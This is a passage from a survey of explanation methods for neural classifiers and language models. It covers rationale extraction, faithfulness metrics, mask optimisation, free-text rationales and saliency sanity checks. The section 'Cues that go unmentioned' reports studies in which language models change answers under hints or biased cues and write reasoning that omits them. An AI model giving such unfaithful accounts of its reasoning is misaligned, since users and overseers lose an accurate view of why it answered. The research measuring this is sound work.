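| Generator and encoder | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| HardKuma | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.50 | not listed | 0.44 |
| FRESH with gradients | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| FRESH with attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

FRESH was also much more stable. With unbroken extracts from the film sentences, the F1 score of FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 over five random starting points, while that of the generator and encoder ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. The comparison may be a little unfair to the older methods. They tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut their extracts to the fixed length at test time, but the classifiers had not been trained on extracts cut this way.

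FRESH guarantees that the final classifier used only the selected words. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't explain why those words were selected or how the classifier used them.

### When the selection gives away the label

A selector that reads the whole text can predict the label and encode it in its choice of words. Yu and colleagues describe a selector that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can learn this code and predict every label correctly. The extract is short, unbroken and sufficient, but it does not explain the label. The selector could equally pick a full stop from positive texts and a comma from negative ones.

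Basic training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards both networks for the same accurate prediction. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues had the generator predict the label before selecting words. For a review that compared a beer to swamp water, the generator selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

Their remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words left out. The generator's cost gains the term

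max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss and h is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the predictor's loss is 0.1. If the extract is a code and all the evidence is left out, the complement predictor can also reach a loss of about 0.1, so the penalty is 0.5. If the extract contains all the evidence, the complement predictor has to guess between two labels. Its loss is then about 0.7, and the penalty is 0.

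The third network also makes the generator select redundant evidence. In a review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful", the original training objective favours selecting only one of them, since either is enough for the prediction and each selected word adds to the penalty. The complement predictor could make the same prediction from the word left out, so the generator now has to select both.

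This remedy is only partial, since a generator could select all the evidence and still add a signal. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes another problem, called interlocking. Early in training, the selections are close to random. If the predictor adapts to them too quickly, a better selection may give a worse prediction at first, and training then doesn't push the generator towards better selections. Other researchers have tried to prevent these failures by using several generators, or by making the generator and predictor share an encoder so that they respond to similar features.

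Pretrained language models seem to have made the problem worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) compared BERT with a GRU, an older kind of network, and found more severe failures with BERT. It attributes this to other words correlating with the real evidence, and so with the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) found that a predictor can remain accurate when the generator selects trivial patterns, and warns that this can happen even with clean datasets. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an extract contains the real reason.

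The model in *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) predicts an answer from each sentence on its own, and the sentence that gives the most confident answer becomes the rationale, with no separate selector. A sentence's score can't depend on the rest of the document, so the choice of rationale is much less able to encode a label computed from other sentences.

Their model checked factual claims against Wikipedia passages with 90.1% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for ordinary BERT. It had an F1 score of 79.7 for finding the sentences marked as evidence, though it wasn't trained on those marks. On film reviews, however, its accuracy was only 60.6%, while BERT's was 90.1%. A mostly positive review may contain a very negative sentence, and a model that bases its answer on the sentence it is most confident about can't weigh that sentence against the rest.

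### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

In 2019, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined seven datasets with human-marked extracts into one benchmark and proposed two scores for faithfulness:

comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability without the rationale

sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability with the rationale alone

Both metrics use the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. If this is 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 without the rationale and 0.85 with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means that the rationale is closer to being sufficient, and some later papers reverse the scale.

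Comprehensiveness measures how necessary the whole extract is. If an extract contains only x1, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are both 0 in the "either" model and both 1 in the "both" model, so it passes one test and fails the other in each model. An extract with both inputs has the ideal scores in each model, 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. Complete evidence therefore scores well, but the scores don't show how its parts work together.

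For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues apply the formulas to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. This procedure is a deletion and insertion test with few steps, so it has the same problem: removing words can create inputs unlike those the model was trained on. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the same warning about sufficiency, which is often measured with most of the text removed.

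ERASER separately measures plausibility by comparing the model's extracts with those people marked. Suppose a model selects a span of six words, a person marks a span of eight, and five words are in both. The overlap is 5 of the 9 words in either span, or 56%, which counts as a match because the threshold is 50%. For individual words, precision is 5/6 and recall is 5/8, which gives an F1 score of 0.71.

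Methods can rank differently on plausibility and faithfulness. On film reviews, attention agreed with people better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure where random scores got 0.259. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129. LIME may have had an advantage because it is based on removing words, as is the comprehensiveness test.

DeYoung and colleagues also trained the generator and encoder on these datasets. When the model had no human-marked extracts to learn from, its word-level agreement with people was zero on five of the seven datasets. On one of those five, a claim-checking dataset, its predictions still had an F1 score of 0.718. Adding the marked extracts to training raised agreement on that dataset to 0.234 but left the prediction score almost unchanged, at 0.719.

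Researchers can also train an extractor directly on the scores. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) jointly trained a classifier and an extractor for accuracy, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and similarity to human extracts. Its best version beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on a combined measure. This shows that the goals are compatible to some degree, but a model trained on a test's formula may improve its score without its extracts becoming more faithful in other respects.

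ERASER's scores are still used for large language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes them from log-probabilities, which would change the 0.55 and 0.05 in the example to 0.94 and 0.06. The log version gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A fall from 0.02 to 0.002 counts as 2.3 instead of 0.018.

*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) applies the scores to evidence that language models cite, including cases where the explanation is in English but the text is not. If sufficiency improves while comprehensiveness worsens, the paper treats this as a sign that the cited evidence has become more like a summary. A summary sentence may be enough for the prediction, but removing it changes the prediction little if the details remain elsewhere in the text. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*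 (2026) treats comprehensiveness as one of several criteria for faithfulness, which can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

### What people mark

People agree fairly well on which words support a label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement in ERASER's datasets ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. But how many words people mark depends heavily on the instructions. In the original film-review dataset, the marked passages cover about 7% of the words. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the supporting evidence, people marked about 31%. The same model's agreement with the human rationale can therefore vary a lot depending on the instructions people were given.

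*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports faithfulness scores for human extracts from six datasets, and the scores were often poor. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of four kinds of model, comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, human extracts were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler classifiers.

Some of the failures came from the words people selected. One extract, chosen to support a claim about an album's release year, left out the album's title, so nothing in the model's input linked the date to the album. In another case, a person marked only one of two insults in a comment, and removing it barely changed the prediction because the other insult remained.

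The scores caused other failures. One classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so marking no words was a perfectly sufficient rationale for that label. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each extract with an empty text. In the earlier example, the probability was 0.90 for the full text and 0.85 for the extract alone. Suppose it is 0.20 for an empty text. Removing every word then lowers the probability by 0.70, and the extract recovers 0.65 of that, so its corrected sufficiency is 0.93, where 1 is best. If the empty text gives 0.80 instead, the extract recovers only half of the 0.10 drop, and its corrected sufficiency is 0.5.

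They also found a way to tell redundant evidence from evidence that only works together. They removed random words from the human extracts and measured how quickly both qualities declined. The two small models show why this works, starting from an extract with both inputs and dropping x1:

| After dropping x1 from the extract | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the extract alone | stays at 1 | falls from 1 to 0 |
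| Score with the rest of the input | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 0 |
| Conclusion | The inputs are redundant | The inputs depend on each other |

In film reviews and personal attacks, the human extracts behaved mostly like the "either" model, since such texts tend to repeat their message. In reading questions that require several sentences, they behaved more like the "both" model. Carton and colleagues removed words at 21 different rates, with several random trials at each, which is more informative than a single pair of scores but takes far more computation.

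Human extracts can be helpful even when their scores are low. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with human extracts than with full texts in at least one of two set-ups. The set-ups differed in whether the model had also trained on extracts. Human extracts can thus contain good evidence for a label without showing what a particular model relied on.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) evaluated rationales extracted to explain predicted outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. It used corrected scores like those of Carton and colleagues, and found that legal experts disagreed with the rationales. A lawyer and a classifier can reach the same outcome for different reasons, so the experts' disagreement alone doesn't show that the rationales misrepresent the classifier.

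### Optimising a mask over words or pixels

Input mask optimisation finds an extract for an existing classifier without training a selector. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, describe a version called MaRC, which they first published in 2023. It gives each word a mask value m between 0 and 1 and builds two altered texts:

- kept text = m × word + (1 − m) × padding
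- removed text = (1 − m) × word + m × padding

The masks blend embeddings, and gradient steps adjust them so that the classifier gives the label a high probability on the kept text (sufficiency) and a low probability on the removed text (comprehensiveness). A single objective combines both criteria, and a further penalty keeps the extract small.

To select phrases rather than scattered words, MaRC lets each word influence the masks of its neighbours. Word i has a weight w and a width σ, and it adds w × exp(−distance²/σ) to the total for every word, including itself. With w = 3 and σ = 4, it adds 3 to its own total, 2.3 to each neighbour's and 1.1 to those of words two places away. A sigmoid function turns the totals into masks. Another penalty encourages large widths, but the masks can still have a sharp boundary where the evidence supports one.

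MaRC repeats this search for every text, which takes two to three minutes with BERT. Brinner and Zarrieß's other 2025 paper trains a model, RTP, to produce such masks directly. One network classifies the full text and outputs a mask for each label at the same time. During training, the network also runs on the kept and removed texts to evaluate the masks, but it isn't trained to classify those texts. The masks therefore have to fit the classifier, while in the generator-encoder model the classifier also adapts to the extracts. The table shows their results on film reviews.

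| Method | Classification F1 | Agreement with people (F1) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and encoder | 0.930 | 0.449 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| The same with a complement predictor | 0.955 | 0.422 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| Shapley values | 0.965 | 0.390 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| MaRC | 0.965 | 0.404 | 0.036 | 0.478 |
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.466 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

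RTP was best or tied for best on every measure here, although its training objective closely matches the last two columns. On a harder dataset of biology abstracts, it again had the highest comprehensiveness, but several other methods had better sufficiency.

RTP also gives up the guarantee that motivated separate selectors, because its classifier reads the full text and words outside the rationale can affect the prediction. If someone must be certain that a classifier didn't use a person's name, for example, a model that never receives the name is safer than one with a high comprehensiveness score. For most other purposes, RTP's better accuracy and more complete extracts probably matter more than the guarantee.

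The same objective works on images with some changes. Pixels have neighbours in two dimensions, so a compact rationale is a connected region instead of a phrase. Strange masks are also more likely with images, so MaRC adds a penalty for differences between adjacent pixels. It also averages over several backgrounds, such as plain colours or a blurred copy, because any single background might resemble part of the photograph. Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs with a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

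| Method | Sufficiency, ResNet-101 | Comprehensiveness, ResNet-101 | Sufficiency, ViT-B/16 | Comprehensiveness, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.196 | 0.612 | 0.139 | 0.596 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.600 | 0.161 | 0.640 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.641 | 0.261 | 0.641 |
| Occlusion | 0.324 | 0.606 | 0.194 | 0.486 |
| Plain gradient | 0.442 | 0.599 | 0.355 | 0.528 |

MaRC had the best sufficiency for both networks, but its lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet-101 was negligible and its comprehensiveness was unremarkable. Brinner and Zarrieß explain that Integrated Gradients often picks pixels scattered over the whole image, and their removal quickly disrupts a classifier. MaRC favors connected regions, so it can't select pixels this way. A high comprehensiveness score may therefore reflect damage to the picture as well as the removal of evidence, while sufficiency better fits the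 idea of a readable extract.

The choice of output to optimise also affects how much of an object the mask keeps. In one photograph of an animal, a mask optimised for the label's probability relative to all other labels kept only the head and tail, which distinguished the animal from similar classes. A mask optimised mostly for the label's own score, without comparing it to the others, kept nearly everything that indicated the animal.

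## Writing a rationale in free text

A mask or an extract shows which parts of an input matter, but not how they combine to support an answer. A free-text rationale can show this because it isn't limited to the words of the input. That freedom also makes it harder to verify, since researchers can test an extract by running a classifier on it alone, but a written reason may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

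### The limits of highlighting

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two sentences, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and here it contradicts it. A good saliency map would highlight "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", but it would not show that the two phrases conflict. The same phrases would matter if the second sentence said that the adult was not empty-handed, but the label would be different. Seeing how the phrases relate requires the background knowledge that holding a stick takes a hand, and a saliency map can't highlight this because neither sentence states it.

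A heat map also can't easily show that something is absent. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, asked a model "Is it cloudy?" about a photograph of a clear sky. The evidence for "no" is the absence of clouds. A map can highlight patches of sky, but it could look the same for an overcast sky and the answer "yes". The model wrote that the sky was clear blue and had no clouds in it, which distinguishes the two cases.

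The heat map is sometimes a better explanation than the text. Asked whether a man was leaning forward, the same model wrote only that he was riding a wave, but its heat map made the lean easy to see.

### Training on people's explanations

Early systems learned to write reasons from examples. Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI by collecting explanations for SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. Annotators saw the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. They also had to use some words they hadn't highlighted, because an explanation needs to link the highlighted ones. The explanation for the adult with the stick was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

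Written explanations are harder to produce by a shortcut than labels are. Camburu and colleagues trained networks that saw only the second sentence of each pair. The networks got 66 of 100 labels right, since words like "nobody" are common in contradictions, but they got only about 7 of 100 explanations right.

Park and colleagues collected about 42,000 explanations of answers to questions about photographs, and 54,000 explanations of how people could tell what someone in a photograph was doing. For some of the photographs, people also outlined the regions that justified the answer. Their model uses one attention map to predict the answer. It then computes a second attention map from the image, the question and the predicted answer, and writes a sentence based on the regions in that map.

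The second map matched people's outlines better, with a rank correlation of 0.34 for the questions and 0.39 for the activities, compared with 0.22 and 0.01 for the first map. Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write explanations also helps a model point to the evidence. But the model computed the second map after choosing its answer. Only the first map took part in the decision, so the improvement is in plausibility rather than faithfulness.

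Explanations written for text don't carry over well to images. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) reused the e-SNLI explanations for a task in which a photograph replaces the first sentence of each pair. In a sample of 100 pairs, only 57% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were relevant. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a dog plays with a tennis ball. The explanation is about the dog jumping because the original sentence contained "jumping", but a model that receives the photograph isn't given that sentence.

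Marasović and colleagues also showed that a reason can seem plausible while depending little on the evidence. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to justify answers to questions about people's actions and motives in film scenes. People judged 61% of the reasons plausible for the best version, which received information about the image, and 53% for a version that received only the question and the answer. They judged 87% of human-written reasons plausible. Every version of the model received the correct answer, so none of the models' reasons could describe how a model had reached it.

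### Explaining before or after the answer

Camburu and colleagues built two systems that predict a label and write an explanation, in opposite orders. In the first, a classifier chose the label and an attached network wrote an explanation starting from it. In the second, one network wrote an explanation of the sentence pair, and a separate network predicted the label from that explanation alone. They graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

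| System | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Explaining before predicting the label gave better explanations but slightly lower accuracy, though the systems differed in more than the order. Camburu and colleagues tuned the first system for label accuracy and the other two for explanation quality, and adding attention accounts for about 14 percentage points of the gain in correct explanations. An explanation counted as correct if it gave a good reason for the label, whether or not the model used that reason.

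Explaining first also has an advantage by design: the second network receives only the explanation, so it can't rely on anything else. But as with extractive rationales, the first network may give away the label, in this case through its wording. The phrase "so it is not empty-handed" reveals a contradiction even to someone who hasn't read the two sentences. When Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on people's explanations alone, it predicted the right label 96.8% of the time.

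Without special training, today's chatbots can give an answer and then the reason for it, or reason step by step before answering, which is called chain of thought. The second option resembles explain-then-predict. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt to the reasoning to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the model can also take a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. Chatbots always have this shortcut because they can still read the question when they write the answer, unlike Camburu and colleagues' second network.

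### Turning scores into sentences

Another approach is to compute an attribution and then describe it in words. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) did this for BERT classifiers of film reviews and news articles, starting from Integrated Gradients scores. In one version, they put high-scoring words and phrases into fixed sentence templates. In the other, they gave GPT-3.5, a chatbot model, the text with a score after each word and asked it to explain the prediction.

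A sentence can't include every score, so Feldhus and colleagues measure its coverage, which is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that belongs to the words it mentions. If the words of "definitely a girl movie" have scores of 0.75, 0.14, −0.31 and 0.15, their absolute values add up to 1.35. A sentence that mentions "definitely" and "girl" accounts for 1.06 of this, so its coverage is 79%.

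GPT-3.5's sentences were fluent but often didn't match the scores. For one news article, it presented "group" and "growth" as important, although their scores were among the lowest. For a film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It also added associations, such as that certain words go with positive emotions, in 48% of the explanations for reviews and 90% of those for news. BERT may not have learned these associations. Only the words and their scores are connected to BERT, and they are only as faithful as Integrated Gradients is.

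The ten participants in a study still found GPT-3.5's sentences easier to understand than heat maps, for both film reviews and news. For film reviews, they rated the sentences 5.9 out of 7 for ease of understanding and the heat maps 4.4. They guessed BERT's prediction correctly slightly more often with the sentences for film reviews (94% against 91%), but slightly less often for news (78% against 80%).

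Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, add words to Class Activation Maps. If such a map highlights a bird's beak, the network may be using the beak's shape, colour or texture, and the map can't show which. TextCAM tries to name the property in four steps:

1. For each channel in the network's last convolutional layer, find the training images that activate it most and those that activate it least.
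2. Compute embeddings of these images with CLIP, a separate model that gives images and phrases comparable embeddings, and find the direction that best separates the two groups.
3. Multiply each channel's direction by the channel's activation and its weight in the class score, and add up the results.
4. From a prepared vocabulary, choose a few words whose CLIP embeddings together best match the total.

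If a channel that responds to red things contributes 2 to the total and one that responds to round things contributes 0.2, the total points mostly towards "red". The activations, weights and image sorting come from the network TextCAM explains, while the words come from CLIP and the vocabulary. If the network relies on a watermark and the vocabulary has no word for one, TextCAM will return some other word.

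Zhao and colleagues tested this on pictures of coloured cubes and balls, with one classifier for shape and another for colour. For a blue cube, the two heat maps were nearly identical, but TextCAM's top word was "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. The top word was right for all 100 test images with each classifier. This demonstrates well what words add to a map, but the test was easy because the vocabulary had only six words.

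In another experiment, the researchers switched off 175 of the 2,048 channels in a shape classifier that had learned to rely partly on colour. Its accuracy on pictures with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. However, they found those channels with a separate probe trained on colour labels, so the result is only weak evidence that TextCAM's own words are right.

### Cues that go unmentioned

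When a model writes its own reasons, there are no computed scores to compare them with. Researchers therefore often add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. As Jia and Mu (2026) recount in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models justified biased answers without acknowledging the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when models trained to reason relied on hints, they often mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

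Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran a similar experiment on three small Llama and Gemma models. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switched to that option, a second language model judged whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Other hints hid the answer in metadata or marked it with black squares. For every model, dataset and kind of hint, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the switched answers.

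Only 36% of the mentions reported by the judge in this experiment were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. It therefore reported about 86% as many mentions as there were (0.31/0.36). If these error rates hold throughout, the overall result is about right, but the judge's verdict on any single explanation is very unreliable.

Models mention cues in an image even less often than cues in text. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked vision-language models which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. The text cues included a written hint and asterisks around one option. The matching image cues were a hint printed on the picture and a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned the text cues fairly often, the printed hint less often, and the thicker box almost never.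 Other models rarely mentioned any of the cues, regardless of how much the cues affected their answers.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested cues that occur naturally in photographs. When telling water birds from land birds, every model sometimes reported using the background. When judging whether a celebrity was blond, none reported using the person's gender, although it affected their answers and many of them mentioned it. The researchers suspect that models report using a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, written reasons are least informative about the biases that people most want to find. A heat map doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it might reveal the thicker box. It would be less useful for the celebrities, because the hair and many signs of gender are in the same part of the picture.

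In their rationales, some models reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other. One model, for example, wrote that a refrigerator looked more distant than a door, and then that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they could help to detect a bias that is missing from the rationale, but they were rarer with image cues.

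### Editing the evidence an explanation cites

Hints only test for influences that researchers thought of in advance. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, start from the model's own explanation. They ask a vision-language model a question about an image and have it explain its answer. A language model picks out the visual features mentioned in the explanation, and an image editor changes one of them. After automatically checking that the edit stayed within the right region, they ask the original question again.

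In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. When Ding and colleagues replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, the model gave the same answer and again cited the strings.

An answer can rightly stay the same after the image is edited. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car after the headlights are removed, as the "either" model would, but its explanation should no longer mention the headlights. A response therefore scores 1 only if both the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited image, and 0 otherwise.

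On 300 pairs of images and questions, six models had average scores from 0.44 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.60 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). All six are now old, and newer models may do better. For each model, the answer fitted the first edit more often than the explanation did, so the models sometimes updated their answer but still cited evidence that was gone. The scores depend somewhat on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 with Qwen3 and 0.54 with GPT-5.2. But the automatic verdict matched the human one in 83 of the 88 cases where two annotators agreed.

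A failure is harder to interpret. The model with the racket may never have used the strings, which would make its original explanation unfaithful, or it may have used them the first time and then failed to detect that they were gone, which is an error of perception. Ding and colleagues also point out that passing doesn't prove that an explanation reflects the model's internal process. Because they edit only the features that an explanation cites, their test would miss an influence that the explanation omits, which is what the hint experiments are designed to catch.

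### When the written steps do the work

Zaman and Srivastava dispute the usual conclusion from the hint experiments. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete, since a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They had models answer each question many times and measured how often at least one of k explanations mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, the rate was close to 90% for a Gemma model.

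This only weakly supports their view, because the chance of at least one mention rises with k in any case. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it. They reply that the figure barely rose for the metadata and the black squares, but the same would happen if the models almost never mentioned those hints. Someone who reads a single explanation would still usually miss the hint.

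Their second argument is stronger. They separated the hint's effect into two parts by combining prompts and reasoning from different runs:

- The direct effect is the change in the hinted option's probability when they add the hint but keep the original reasoning.
- The indirect effect is the change when they leave the hint out but use the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it.

Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.1 with the original prompt and reasoning, 0.4 with only the hint added, and 0.5 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.3 and the indirect effect 0.4. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer rather than just justifying it afterwards. But a reader would learn only which arguments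 moved the model towards that option, not that a remark about a professor had prompted them.

The written steps also matter more for some tasks than for others. Jia and Mu took correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, changed one step to make it wrong, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They then checked whether the error reached the final answer.

| Task | Usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected the error | Error reached the answer |
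|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column is reliable. A judge decided whether a model had ignored an error or corrected it, and the share of recovered solutions classed as "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the judge's instructions were worded.

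Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in the school mathematics but inserted false statements in the other tasks, so they also tried swapping the two kinds of error. False statements in school mathematics carried through to the answer only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in hard arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of error. The model needs its written steps to solve a hard problem but can solve an easy one without them, so on easy problems the steps are poor evidence of how it found the answer.

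A model may be using its reasoning even when an error fails to spread, because it has to use a step in order to correct it. Errors also spread less in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to check its own work. Jia and Mu limit their claim to whether the text influences the answer, so the text may still misdescribe the computation inside the model.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies leave-one-out to the model's own reasoning, deleting one sentence at a time rather than corrupting it. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, and a single sentence was almost never sufficient. On the sixth task, medical questions, only 24% were necessary.

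The high figures are better evidence than the low ones. If removing a sentence changes the answer, the model was probably using it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used its reasoning, or another sentence may have made the same point.

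## Testing whether an attribution matches the model

Researchers test attributions by damaging the model to see if the map changes, by building data in which only one clue can explain a correct answer, by removing whatever the map highlights, and by comparing the map with regions that experts have marked.

### Resetting the weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on Inception v3, an image classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original.

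They also shuffled the labels of some training images and trained new networks until they reproduced over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised individual images without learning what images with the same label have in common. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map couldn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

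Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers had random weights. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation maps, but they still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so a person could easily mistake them for real explanations.

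The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of the network had become random. But the signs of their scores lost all correlation with the original signs almost as soon as the top layers became random.

Multiplying by the input explains this. Suppose a pixel in a white digit has a value of 1 and a slope of 0.4, and a pixel in the black background has a value of 0 and a slope of 0.6. Gradient times input gives them scores of 0.4 and 0. If random weights change the slopes to −0.7 and 0.5, the scores become −0.7 and 0. The digit stands out both times because the black background always scores 0, whatever its slope. The digit pixel's score does change sign, but many heat maps don't show signs.

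Adebayo and colleagues compare saliency maps that outline an object to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. People may accept the outline as an explanation because they expect the evidence to be where the object is.

These tests can rule a method out, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is faithful. A method that returned random numbers would also give a different map for the damaged network.

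### The same test on text

The results for images don't hold for text. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the weight test on Inception and on a BERT model that classifies film-review sentences. It compared ordinary Integrated Gradients with a version that doesn't multiply by the difference between each input and its baseline.

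For images, the maps made without that factor looked random once the third layer had been reset, while ordinary Integrated Gradients still showed the object. Structural similarity to the original map was almost twice as high with the factor as without it. For BERT, both versions passed, because the typical similarity between the word scores before and after resetting was close to zero.

Text avoids this problem because Integrated Gradients scores a word by adding up the products for all the numbers in its embedding. Those numbers are a mix of positive and negative, and they contain no outline that could show up in the attribution. With random weights, the products for one token might be 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, which add up to 0, while those for a neighbouring token might be 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.1. The positive and negative products largely cancel, so little of the input's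 own pattern remains in the scores.

The 2018 result is therefore not a good reason to reject Integrated Gradients for text. However, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested only one language model and averaged over just ten examples. Resetting the weights also made the image network's output much less smooth, which made the approximation of Integrated Gradients less accurate, so some of the change in the image maps may be numerical error. They advise computing a map both with and without the multiplication, which takes little computation and shows how much of the result comes from the input.

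### When the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the weight test can fail a method for the wrong reason. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it, as a trained network should. The two networks' maps would then look alike even if both were correct.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use other parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Guided Backpropagation now gave different maps for the trained and random networks, and highlighted the object relevant to the trained network's task.

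Yona and Greenfeld found the same with photographs. They put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes, in this case the espresso. The maps for the fine-tuned network highlighted the espresso, while those for an untrained network highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld conclude that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer either.

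However, they judged the maps by eye, and passing on some tasks doesn't cancel a failure on others. The 2018 result still applies to ordinary photographs, which are what someone debugging an ordinary image classifier works with. But the criticism shows that developers should run the test on their own task instead of relying on a published list of methods that pass or fail.

### Planting the evidence

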